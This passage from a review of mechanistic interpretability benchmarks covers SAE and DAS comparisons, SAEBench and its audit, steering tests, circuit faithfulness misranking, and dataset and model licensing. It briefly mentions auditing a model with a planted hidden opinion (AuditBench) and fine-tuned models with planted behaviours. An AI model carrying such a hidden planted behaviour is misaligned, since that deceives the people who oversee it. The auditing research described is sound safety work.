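| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, also trained for Isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Ordinary DAS is trained only to change the chosen attribute. When Huang and colleagues also trained it to preserve the others, its score on new wordings rose by 8.3 points. This version needed only about 4% of the vector's dimensions.

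No method fully separated certain pairs of attributes. Changing a city's country also tended to change its language, and changing its latitude changed its longitude. All five supervised methods in that comparison did poorly on the same pairs despite different training objectives, so the model may store these facts together. If so, no method could score 100%, and the highest possible score is unknown. By contrast, DAS with the extra training could separate language from continent.

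The SAE had two disadvantages. It reconstructs the vector imperfectly, so it changes the vector even before any intervention, whereas the other featurisers are rotations or selections of dimensions, which are almost exactly reversible. Huang and colleagues also chose the SAE's features with a simple classifier, but trained the masks and DAS directly on the results of interventions. MIB removed the second disadvantage by training a mask over the SAE features, but these features still did no better than raw dimensions.

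### Contrasts in grammar

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) uses grammatical contrasts instead of facts. For example, a model should prefer "is" after "The author near the senators" and "are" after "The authors near the senators", which differ only in the number of the subject. CausalGym has 29 such tasks, 28 of them adapted from SyntaxGym, a set of tests of whether language models follow English grammar. Each SyntaxGym test suite had fewer than 50 items, too few to train supervised methods, so Arora and colleagues turned the sentences into templates.

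Each method gets a single direction in the hidden vector. The researchers change the first sentence's value along that direction to the second sentence's value, and measure how far the prediction moves:

log( p("is") / p("are") before the change × p("are") / p("is") after it )

If "is" was nine times as probable as "are" before the change and "are" is three times as probable as "is" after it, the score is log(9 × 3), or about 3.3. A score of 0 means no effect. For every task, Arora and colleagues trained on 400 examples and tested on another 100, then averaged the scores over layers.

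DAS scores much higher than the other methods on this measure. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, it scores 9.95, compared with 3.42 for a linear probe, an ordinary classifier that predicts the grammatical category from the vector. But earlier work had shown that DAS is powerful enough to make a model follow an arbitrary rule, so a large effect may partly reflect this ability. Arora and colleagues also tested each method on arbitrary mappings and adjusted its score for its success there. They call the adjusted score selectivity.

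| Model size (parameters) | DAS, effect | Probe, effect | DAS, selectivity | Probe, selectivity | Difference in means, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 160 million | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

The difference in means is the average activation for one category minus the average for the other. It needs no training by gradient descent, yet it is more selective than DAS in the three largest models. Linear probes are more selective than DAS in every model with 160 million parameters or more. Arora and colleagues reported the better of two probes for those models, which gives probes a slight advantage, but the gap of 1.31 in the largest model seems too big for that advantage to explain.

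Arora and colleagues nevertheless conclude that DAS is the most effective method, and it does have the largest unadjusted effect. But selectivity is the more relevant score when the aim is to find a direction the model already uses, and DAS leads on selectivity only in the smallest models.

### Whether DAS is a fair rival to SAEs

DAS can be expected to score higher than an SAE because it learns from examples of the variable it has to find, which the SAE never sees. Mueller and colleagues treat DAS as an upper target for unsupervised featurisers.

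Whether the comparison is fair depends on what the user already knows. Someone who wants to locate the carried digit can write the program and the pairs, so they have no reason to prefer a method that doesn't use them. But DAS must be trained again for each variable, and it can't reveal a variable that nobody has thought of. In AuditBench, SAE features about AI governance helped an investigator discover a planted opinion on regulation. With DAS, the investigator would have had to guess the topic first.

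Comparing SAE features with raw dimensions is much fairer than comparing them with DAS, since MIB trains a mask for both on the same pairs. The SAE's result against raw dimensions is a more serious criticism than its loss to DAS, but it isn't decisive. A mask may select many raw dimensions and copy a large part of the vector, which helps IIA but leaves nothing a person could read. MIB does not reward a featuriser for using few features or features with a recognisable meaning, which are the main reasons to train an SAE.

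### SAEBench's eight measures

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs on properties that IIA does not measure. Developers had mostly judged a new SAE by how accurately it reconstructs the hidden vector with a given number of active features. This proxy is convenient because it needs no labels, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every vector with a single active feature and still explain nothing.

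SAEBench keeps reconstruction as one of eight measures.

| Measure | Test |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. How well does the model still predict the next token? |
| Automated interpretability | A language model describes a feature from examples. Does the description predict which other texts activate it? |
| Sparse probing | Can a classifier that sees only one or a few features recognise a concept, such as a profession? |
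| Feature absorption | Does a general feature fail on some cases because narrower features have taken them over? |
| RAVEL | Can the features change one attribute without changing others? |
| Unlearning | Does suppressing features about dangerous biology remove that knowledge and spare the rest? |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | A classifier has learned to use gender to guess a profession. Does removing a few gender features correct it? |
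| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Does removing one category's features harm the classifier for that category and no other? |

Feature absorption is a side effect of rewarding sparsity. If one feature detects words that begin with S and another detects a particular S-word, the representation is sparser when only the second responds to that word. The general feature might then fire on 95% of S-words and miss the other 5% for no obvious reason.

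Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features at the same time, ranked fifth for reconstruction among SAEs with fewer than 100 active features. But in the usual range of 40 to 200 active features, they did best on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. A developer who looked only at reconstruction would have rejected them. Enlarging an SAE from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction and automated interpretability in every design but generally worsened absorption and, in most designs, SCR.

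The reconstruction proxy is therefore a poor guide to the other measures, though most of those are proxies too. Unlearning is the closest to a practical task, and it uses the only available test set that Gemma-2 2B could answer well enough. The results also depend on the subject model, since the Matryoshka advantage on SCR did not appear in the much smaller Pythia-160M.

SAEs' one clear success over raw dimensions in SAEBench is in sparse probing, where every SAE beat a classifier that used the same number of dimensions from the hidden vector and scored 0.65. This is consistent with MIB's result if SAEs concentrate a concept into fewer units without making it easier to replace. On RAVEL, Karvonen and colleagues trained DAS together with a mask as an upper reference, which scored 0.87. They trained it for ten passes through the data and the SAE masks for two, so its lead over SAEs partly reflects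 longer training.

### Testing SAEBench itself

Chanin (2026), who helped create SAEBench, audited six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* One of the six is sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

Chanin began the audit by measuring random variation, running each measure five times on the same SAE for Gemma-2 2B and changing only the random seed. The last column gives the smallest difference between two single runs that would be reliable at the 95% level.

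| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

A TPP score near 0.09 could nearly double by chance. Averaging over several seeds would reduce this noise but wouldn't correct a score that measures the wrong thing.

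Chanin tested the benchmarks on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. He trained 35 SAEs of five designs on them and compared each SAE's benchmark scores with how closely its features matched the real ones. He also included a perfect SAE with exactly the right features, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 features removed, SCR had a correlation of −0.64 with the true match, so better SAEs tended to score worse. TPP with ten features removed had a correlation of −0.03. Sparse probing scores tracked the true match much better, with correlations of up to 0.87 depending on the task, but on simple tasks almost every SAE scored above 0.99, even though their true match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Automated interpretability and RAVEL require real language, so he could not test them this way.

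Chanin then followed SAEs for Gemma through training. With 500 features removed, SCR and TPP scores fell during training, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. He recommends that researchers stop using both measures.

This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, because two of their five wins were on SCR and TPP. Their results on RAVEL, sparse probing and absorption still support them, although Chanin did not audit absorption. Similar SAEs are also harder to distinguish. When Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished them. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, and the other three were RAVEL disentanglement and two versions of sae-probes. For several scores, each of three training seeds produced a different winner.

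Reconstruction measures best detect small improvements in SAEs, but Karvonen and colleagues found that they poorly predict results on the other measures. An improvement claimed from one SAEBench run on similar SAEs deserves little confidence unless it also appears in sae-probes or RAVEL and holds across training seeds.

In another 2026 result, which Chanin reports, Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with random features matched trained SAEs on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. A benchmark should therefore include a random SAE as a control, just as MIB includes random circuits.

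### Contrasting stories

Some SAE scores depend on a language model as a judge, which adds cost and another source of error. *CE-Bench* (2025) avoids the judge by using pairs of contrasting stories. A feature for a concept should respond differently to two stories that differ in that concept, and researchers can calculate the difference directly from the activations.

*CE-Bench*'s scores have a rank correlation of more than 70% with SAEBench's. In 2025 this was a reasonable way to validate a test that needs less compute, but since Chanin's audit it matters which of SAEBench's measures the new scores agree with. Agreement with SCR or TPP would not count in its favor. Testing *CE-Bench* on artificial SAEs with known features would be more informative, but it uses stories and so requires a model that reads text, which is the same obstacle that automated interpretability faces.

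### Steering compared with a simple request

*AxBench* (2025) tests whether methods can steer a model's writing. The model receives an ordinary instruction, such as "Write a poem", and the method must make it include a concept, such as baseball. With an SAE, the researcher finds a feature labelled "baseball" and holds it at a high value while the model writes. The simplest baseline is to ask for baseball in the prompt.

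A language model rates each text from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it is fluent, whether it follows the instruction, and whether it includes the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

A fluent poem that brings in baseball awkwardly might get ratings of 2, 2 and 1, which give an overall score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method can't make up for a missing concept with good prose or for gibberish with many mentions of baseball.

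Prompting did best by a wide margin, and SAEs did worse than several simple methods, including steering with the difference in means. SAEs also did poorly on other tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), whose datasets became sae-probes, found that logistic regression beat classifiers built on SAE features, even when data was scarce or labels were noisy. The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for SAEs on a safety-related task and said it would give SAE research a lower priority.

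In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied that *AxBench* had tested badly labelled features. Its labels came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with descriptions written by language models. Jørgensen and Hansen instead took labels from the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They matched a feature to a tag if it was active mainly in posts with that tag. After removing rare tags and features with little effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches for each forum. They also chose a steering strength for each feature, while *AxBench* used one strength for all.

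With these changes, SAE steering in Gemma-2 9B roughly matched, on several forums, the published result for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of extra weights. Prompting still scored higher overall. When Jørgensen and Hansen counted only whether the text included the concept, the gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed.

The reply shows that many SAE features have the effects that good labels describe, and that poor labels were part of the problem. It doesn't show that SAEs match LoRA, because the LoRA score comes from the original concepts, while the SAE scores come from 50 matches selected as promising. Prompting also scored higher with the new tags, probably because they are simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher with them too. *AxBench* tests whether a method can steer towards concepts chosen in advance, and a user who needs a concept outside the best 50 would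 get less help from SAEs than these results suggest.

Jørgensen and Hansen also found texts that clearly matched the label but received a concept rating of 0, and suggest giving the judge examples to follow. In a small trial, students rated some texts more generously than the judge did, but the trial gave no clear evidence that the judge favoured one steering method over another.

They accept that prompting will probably remain better for practical use, since developers train models to follow prompts, and they describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model. They see more value in steering as a test of labels. If raising a feature makes the model write about baseball, that is causal evidence for the label "baseball", which a correlation with tagged posts can't provide. For testing labels, the concept rating is more useful than the overall score, which also falls when steering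 makes the text less fluent.

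## Checking whether a higher score means a better explanation

A circuit with a higher faithfulness score can be a worse explanation of the model, and a high IIA can come from the featuriser instead of the network. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, notes that researchers can test a circuit with interventions but have no agreed way to assess whether it is complete, minimal or general. Readers of a benchmark therefore need other ways to tell when its ranking is wrong.

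### When the worse circuit scores higher

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues asked whether faithfulness can favour the worse of two circuits of the same size. Each circuit got two scores:

- **Faithfulness.** On 100 validation prompts, how close are the circuit's output probabilities to the full model's, measured by KL divergence?
- **Agreement.** On 100 other prompts, how often does the circuit give the same answer as the full model, including the model's mistakes? (For Greater-Than, a circuit only had to name a valid year.)

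Suppose circuit A has a divergence of 0.30 and agrees with the model on 97% of prompts, while circuit B has a divergence of 0.25 and agrees on 92%. Geng and colleagues call such a pair misranked, because B scores better on faithfulness but A reproduces the model's answers more often.

They first looked for misranking without using any discovery algorithm. They took a reference circuit and swapped some of its components, from a single one up to 75% of them, for the same number from outside it. They used ten InterpBench models and four tasks in naturally trained models, including one in which GPT-2 small writes an acronym. To measure agreement, they always filled the connections outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, which they call resampling. To measure faithfulness, they tried filling them with resampled activations, averages and zeros. The table shows the percentage of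 pairs of edited circuits that faithfulness misranked.

| Task | Resampled activations | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Greater-Than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Docstring | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronym | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

On Greater-Than with zeros, choosing circuits by faithfulness was slightly worse than choosing at random. The wrongly chosen circuits scored an average of 25.5 percentage points lower on the held-out prompts than the rejected ones.

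Geng and colleagues then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared circuits found by the same method. On the four tasks in naturally trained models, faithfulness with resampled activations misranked 13.2% of the pairs from the edge version of SP, 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG. Changing the measure made little difference, with KL divergence misranking 18.0% of all these pairs, logit difference 16.4% and probability difference 17.6%.

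### How much a misranking costs

With resampled activations, most of these mistakes were small. The four methods produced 959 misranked pairs on the naturally trained models, with a median loss of 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 pairs lost five points or more. Each circuit ran on 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. A different set of 100 prompts might reverse such a difference. The range of 13.2% to 24.4% therefore probably overstates how often faithfulness would lead a researcher to choose a clearly worse circuit. When zeros replaced the activations, the losses were more serious, and 506 of 2,192 misranked pairs lost at least five points.

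The agreement score is limited because it also comes from running the circuit under intervention. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than shows that the same circuits rank differently under zeros than under resampled activations, but not which ranking is closer to the model's real mechanism. When both scores use resampled activations, the remaining disagreement comes from the prompts and from the difference between comparing whole probability distributions and comparing single answers.

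Geng and colleagues defend the agreement score by showing that good circuits score highly on it. The built-in InterpBench circuits agree with their models on 97% to 100% of answers, and the published IOI circuit agrees on 99%. Agreement also generally falls as they swap out more of a reference circuit. This supports the score reasonably well for those tasks, but the published Docstring circuit reaches only 34%, and the circuits from three of the four discovery methods averaged slightly higher. Researchers have used the Docstring circuit as an answer key, so a method that fails to reproduce it may not be wrong.

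### Why the replacement activations matter

Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking partly to what they call context distortion. Suppose an attention head normally receives input from ten earlier components and the circuit keeps three of those connections. The test replaces the other seven inputs with values from another prompt, averages or zeros. The head then processes a mixture that doesn't occur when the model runs normally, and a circuit can score well because its components happen to work with that mixture.

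To test this explanation, the researchers chose 100 misranked pairs with a loss of at least half a percentage point. They left the circuits unchanged and restored the full model's activations on some of the connections outside them. They tried up to 50 selections of connections for each pair and counted a success only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both the validation and test prompts. They succeeded with 96 pairs. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough, typically the connections into a single component.

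This is good evidence that the replacement activations can determine which circuit scores higher. It is weaker evidence that they explain most misrankings, because the researchers selected the pairs and had many attempts at reversing each ranking, which has only two possible orders. The restored activations may also give a circuit information that it can't compute itself, so Geng and colleagues don't propose this procedure as a new score. A simpler check is to score the circuits with two kinds of replacement and distrust any ranking that changes.

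### Other choices that change the score

The replacement is one of several choices that affect faithfulness. Miller and colleagues found that the order of averaging and dividing also matters. Wang and colleagues divided the IOI circuit's average logit difference by the full model's average. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages gives a much higher score. An invented example with two prompts shows why.

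| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Percentage recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500% |
| Average | 2.05 | 1.75 | 287.5% |

Dividing the averages gives 1.75 / 2.05, or about 85%. Averaging the percentages gives 287.5%, because the full model's preference was close to zero on the second prompt.

An average score can also hide failures on individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found that scores on single IOI prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can average close to 100% by overshooting on some prompts and failing on others. They saw this as a sign that the circuit doesn't explain the behaviour on either group, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. The IOI circuit also scored higher on sentences where the repeated name comes first in the list, so changing the proportion of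 these sentences in a dataset would change the average score.

Even when a circuit is built into a model, which connections count as part of it depends on how the test replaces activations. In the Tracr model that computes the fraction of "x", one connection supplies an attention head with the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same for every input of a given length, so replacing this activation with one from another input of the same length changes nothing, while replacing it with zeros destroys the information. The connection is therefore part of the correct circuit if the test uses zeros, but not if it uses counterfactual activations.

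Conmy and colleagues had included such connections in their answer key but also tested the methods with counterfactual activations. When Miller and colleagues matched the key to the replacement and made all three methods score edges, ACDC, SP and HISP recovered the circuits in both Tracr models perfectly. ACDC's AUC of 0.200 on the list-reversing model was therefore largely due to the answer key. A benchmark with known mechanisms should specify which replacement its answer key is for.

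The size of the circuit can affect the score just as much. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in a small Pythia model with a faithfulness of 3.48, far above the full model's 1. As the researchers lowered the threshold to admit more features, the score approached 1 slowly and sometimes moved away from it.

### Statistical tests of a circuit

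A faithfulness score of 0.9 for one circuit doesn't show whether other circuits would score as high. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) develops statistical tests for three properties of an ideal circuit.

| Property | What the test asks |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | Over many prompts, do the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often? |
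| Independence | When the circuit is disabled, is the performance of the rest of the model unrelated to the full model's? |
| Minimality | Does every edge in the circuit matter more than an edge added at random? |

For the minimality test, Shi and colleagues estimated how much removing a useless edge changes the score. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and measured the change, repeating this at least a thousand times for each circuit. They counted one of the circuit's original edges as unnecessary if removing it didn't have a clearly larger effect than removing the random edges.

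Shi and colleagues tested six circuits that researchers had often used as benchmarks. The two from Tracr models passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, the Docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed none. They could remove about half of the Greater-Than edges and a fifth of the IOI edges with little effect on faithfulness. A method scored against either of these circuits loses marks for leaving out the unnecessary edges.

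The Docstring result also shows why one test isn't enough, since a circuit with no unnecessary parts can still lack important ones. The Docstring circuit has no clearly unnecessary edges, but it agreed with the model only 34% of the time in the later study by Geng and colleagues.

Failures in these tests are more informative than passes. A circuit passes if the test finds no fault, and a test with too little data may miss a fault. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens.

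They also ran an easier test that compares each circuit with random circuits from the same model. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits that kept 90% of the model. This is strong evidence that the published circuits contain something important, despite their failures on the stricter tests.

Disabling a circuit was a less reliable check. When counterfactual activations replaced the original ones, disabling the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than disabling the entire model. The effect disappeared when zeros were used instead. Damage therefore doesn't simply measure how much of the mechanism is missing. A mixture of original and counterfactual activations may disrupt the model more than a full set of counterfactual ones, which would be another case of context distortion. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from disabling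 a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

### Circuits that change with the prompts

Another set of prompts for the same task may produce another circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this by bootstrapping. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and ran EAP-IG on each. They then compared every pair of circuits by the Jaccard index:

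J = number of edges in both circuits / number of edges in either circuit

The index ranges from 0 for circuits with no edges in common to 1 for identical circuits. It averaged 0.561 over three tasks and three models. Two 100-edge circuits would have that index if they shared about 72 edges. The circuits varied more in the two versions of Llama-3.2 1B than in GPT-2 small, so finding stable circuits in the usual small model doesn't guarantee finding them in a larger one.

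Some of this variation comes from the subject model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on single prompts, the standard deviation was often about half the mean. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean. Better estimates would remove the extra noise, but an edge's importance would still depend on the prompt.

A method's settings also affect which circuit it finds. For the Greater-Than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings. Six of them produced circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19% to 20% of prompts. Two of those circuits, one with 10 edges and the other with 28, had only three edges in common, and their error rates are too close to give a reason to prefer either one.

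Their IOI results for the same model are less convincing. Those circuits had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Circuits this poor may overlap little simply because the method failed, rather than because the model has several good circuits.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability. A circuit is unstable if it changes when the data change, which more data might fix. A mechanism is non-identifiable if even unlimited data couldn't single out one circuit. Their experiments measure only instability, but according to earlier work they cite, several incompatible circuits can satisfy the usual criteria equally well. If so, comparison with one reference circuit is unfair to a method that finds an equally good alternative.

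They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share about 89 of every 100 edges. However, the index treats all edges alike, so weak edges that appear in only some resamples can lower it even if the important edges never change. A benchmark could avoid this by reporting how often each edge appears, which would also show readers which parts of the circuit they can rely on.

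### Featurisers that are too powerful

A featuriser can raise IIA by doing work that the score attributes to the network. Suppose that a network has memorised sums and never computes a carry, and that its answer depends on a single hidden vector. A researcher could use a lookup table as the featuriser:

1. Take the hidden vectors for 17 + 25 = 42, which has a carry, and 11 + 21 = 32, which doesn't.
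2. Give both vectors the same features except one, which is 1 for the first sum and 0 for the second. Call this feature the carry.
3. Run the network on 17 + 25 and change the carry feature from 1 to 0.
4. Turn the features back into a hidden vector. The table returns the vector for 11 + 21, so the network answers 32.

This is what the program predicts when the carry is removed from 17 + 25. With enough suitable pairs, the featuriser could reach an IIA of 100% even though the network has no carry.

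Causal abstraction is the general name for matching a network to a simpler program through interventions like these. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work by Sutter and colleagues (2025) suggesting that causal abstraction can become too permissive to be informative when nothing limits how complicated the featuriser is.

DAS avoids the lookup table because it can only choose directions in the hidden vector. But this restriction is suitable only if networks store concepts as directions, and Mueller and colleagues suspect that some models may store the carry in another form. A more flexible featuriser might find such a carry, or it might create one that the model doesn't have. Testing on new sums would expose a table that covers only the training sums, but a flexible function could learn a rule that works on new sums too. MIB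 allows entrants to find their featurisers by any method, so a fair comparison should report how flexible each one is.

Running the same procedure on a network with random or shuffled weights helps separate these cases. Such a network hasn't learned to carry, so any high IIA must come largely from the featuriser. Lan and colleagues list omitting such controls as a common pitfall and recommend testing methods on random models, shuffled weights and scrambled labels. A random network can still pass on information about its input, so the gap between the trained and random networks' scores is more informative than the random network's score alone.

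MIB's random circuits show whether a method does better than chance in a trained network. Only a test like the one Conmy and colleagues ran on shuffled weights shows what the method outputs when there is no mechanism to find. The arbitrary mappings that Arora and colleagues used in CausalGym are a comparable control for features.

Searching through many neurons or layers creates false findings even with a simple featuriser. If a researcher tests 1,000 irrelevant neurons at the usual 5% level, about 50 will appear to matter by chance. *High-Dimensional Statistics* suggests that statisticians develop corrections for such searches. Choosing the best of many layers carries the same risk, unless the researcher chooses the layer on one set of prompts and reports its score on another.

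### Two accounts of one mechanism

Peer review can miss these problems. Two peer-reviewed papers, by Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024), reached contradictory conclusions about how small networks learn group operations, such as combining two ways of reordering a list. According to Lan and colleagues, a third paper, by Wu and colleagues (2025), showed that both accounts were partly right but that differences in experimental method had made them impossible to compare.

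A shared test would have revealed the disagreement sooner but might not have resolved it. A leaderboard would have ranked one account above the other, even though each had part of the answer and someone still had to work out how the two fitted together.

Lan and colleagues propose continuous reviewing to encourage this kind of work. Researchers would use a public platform to post replications, failed experiments, criticisms and follow-up results too small for a paper. Other researchers could comment on them at any time, and advice that proved useful would become guidelines. The platform would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so readers could see which other claims are in doubt when one result fails.

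Much of this discussion already takes place in forum threads, chat servers and private messages, where it is hard to find and easily lost. A benchmark could benefit from a permanent place for it, so that someone looking up an SCR score in SAEBench, for example, could also find Chanin's audit of that measure.

The proposal is a position paper, and its main uncertainty is whether people would take part. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform would have little use without active contributors. They also warn that a study can pass a checklist and still be wrong, and they don't want anyone to rely on their system before researchers have tested it.

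### Reading a benchmark table

Before treating a higher score as a better explanation, a reader can check the following points.

- Which activations replaced the missing parts, and does the ranking stay the same with another kind of replacement?
- Is the score close to the full model's, or merely high? How does it vary with the size of the circuit?
- How much do the results vary between prompts, resampled datasets and random seeds? If the gap between two methods is smaller than this variation, treat them as tied.
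- If there is an answer key, which replacement does it assume, and how well does the reference circuit itself reproduce the model's behaviour?
- What do random circuits of the same size score, and what does the method find in a network with shuffled weights?
- For features, how flexible was the featuriser, and could it also have fitted an arbitrary rule?
- Do the scores come from private test items, or could entrants have tuned their methods to the public ones?

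## Licensing and releasing a benchmark

Other researchers can repeat these checks only if they have the prompts, code and models, and permission to use them. A single licence rarely covers all of these because they have different owners. MIB's organisers wrote its IOI templates and scoring code, but the science questions come from ARC and the models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Mueller and colleagues publish the data, code and leaderboard in separate places, so users have to look up the terms for each.

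### The main types of licence

| Type | Example | What users may do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, Apache 2.0 | Use, change and share the work, including commercially | Keep the copyright and licence notices |
| Attribution | CC BY | The same | Credit the makers and mention any changes |
| Share-alike | CC BY-SA | The same | Also release adapted versions under the same licence |
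| Non-commercial | CC BY-NC | Use, change and share the work, but not commercially | Credit the makers |
| Use-restricted | Gemma Terms of Use | Most things, including commercial use | Avoid a list of banned uses and bind later users to it |
| None stated | – | Only what copyright law allows without permission | Ask the owner |

In most countries, the makers of a dataset hold the copyright automatically, so anyone who copies or adapts a dataset released without a licence needs their permission, unless an exception such as fair use applies. People who upload a dataset can only license what they own, so putting a permissive licence on a copy of someone else's dataset doesn't remove the original owner's conditions.

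### A Gemma 2 score on ARC

Suppose a researcher wants to know which features of Gemma-2 2B encode the answer letter for ARC questions. She uses Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs that Google trained on Gemma 2. She takes the prompts and code from MIB, trains a mask over the SAE features, and publishes the mask and its IIA.

Licensing is simple for the code and the sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's GitHub page has an Apache 2.0 badge, and Google released the SAEs under CC BY 4.0 in repositories such as *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*. Licensing is more complicated for the Gemma model and the questions. A researcher may run all four components for academic research if she respects Gemma's banned uses, but her other rights vary by component.

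| Layer | Stated terms | Modify | Redistribute | Use commercially |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's questions | Conflicting | Yes, under CC BY-SA | Yes under one statement, no under another | Yes under one statement, no under another |
| MIB's versions of them | Apache 2.0 | Depends on ARC | Depends on ARC | Depends on ARC |
| MIB's code | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes, with notices | Yes |
| Gemma 2 | Gemma Terms of Use | Yes | Yes, with the same restrictions | Yes, outside the banned uses |
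| Gemma Scope | CC BY 4.0 | Yes | Yes, with credit | Yes |
| Her mask and score | Her choice | Her choice | Her choice | Her choice |

A benchmark can be used for a given purpose only if the licence for every component needed allows it. A company could build a product test from the model, the SAEs and the code, but the licence for the ARC questions might not allow this. The company could write its own multiple-choice questions instead. The SAEs have a permissive licence, but they only work on Gemma's activations, so anyone using them must also follow Gemma's terms.

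Results can have their own licence. For example, *results-mib-test*, a trial repository for MIB results uploaded by the Hugging Face user shunshao, has an MIT tag. Anyone can quote a score without a licence because it is a fact, but other people may want to reuse a trained mask or featuriser, so the researcher should state the terms for those files.

### Conflicting terms for the same questions

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2, 2018) assembled ARC from school science exams. At the top of its dataset page, AI2 gives the licence as CC BY-SA, which allows commercial use and redistribution, but further down it restricts the data to non-commercial research and asks that nobody else distribute it. AI2's copy on Hugging Face is tagged CC BY-SA 4.0 (see albertvillanova, 2023, *Add paper to dataset card*).

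Other descriptions of ARC's licensing add to the confusion. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), who introduced ARC, called it the largest "public-domain" set of its kind. They may only have meant that the questions were publicly available, since work that is legally in the public domain needs no licence. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists no known licence for *ai2_arc*. AI2's *ARC Direct Answer Questions* (2020), which turns some of the ARC questions into open-ended ones, is under CC BY, without the share-alike condition.

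The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) has a copy of the harder questions on Hugging Face, in the *arc_challenge* repository, which is tagged with a different licence, Apache 2.0. MIB reorders the answers and changes their letters, so its prompts are probably adaptations of the originals and would have to keep the CC BY-SA licence. The most sensible reading is that the Apache tag covers only what the organisers added. The repository's 31-byte README file doesn't explain this or credit AI2.

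The conflict may arise because the questions come from different sources. AI2 says a research partner supplied some of them under licence, so AI2 may not hold the same rights to every question. The spreadsheet version of the dataset lists the exam each question came from, so a benchmark builder could keep only questions from exams with clear terms. Otherwise, the safe course is to ask AI2 or follow its stricter statement, which means publishing question identifiers and a script that builds the prompts from AI2's download, instead of publishing the questions.

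### Google's conditions for Gemma

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026) allow people to use, change and share the model, but anyone who shares it must do four things:

- include Google's use restrictions in an enforceable agreement with the recipients, and tell them that the restrictions apply,
- give them a copy of the terms,
- mark any files they have changed,
- add a notice with the wording Google specifies.

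These conditions also apply to "Model Derivatives", which include modified versions of Gemma and works based on it. A fine-tuned Gemma with a planted behaviour is clearly a derivative, so its makers couldn't release it under plain Apache 2.0. An SAE trained on Gemma's activations is less clear, because it doesn't imitate Gemma but could arguably be a work based on it. Google can choose any licence for Gemma Scope because it owns Gemma, but an outside group that trains its own SAEs can't assume it has the same freedom.

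Google claims no rights in Gemma's outputs, so publishing the model's answers or a benchmark score should raise no problem. But providing access through a website or an API counts as distribution, so an organiser who lets visitors patch Gemma on a server would need to pass on the use restrictions even though nobody downloads the weights.

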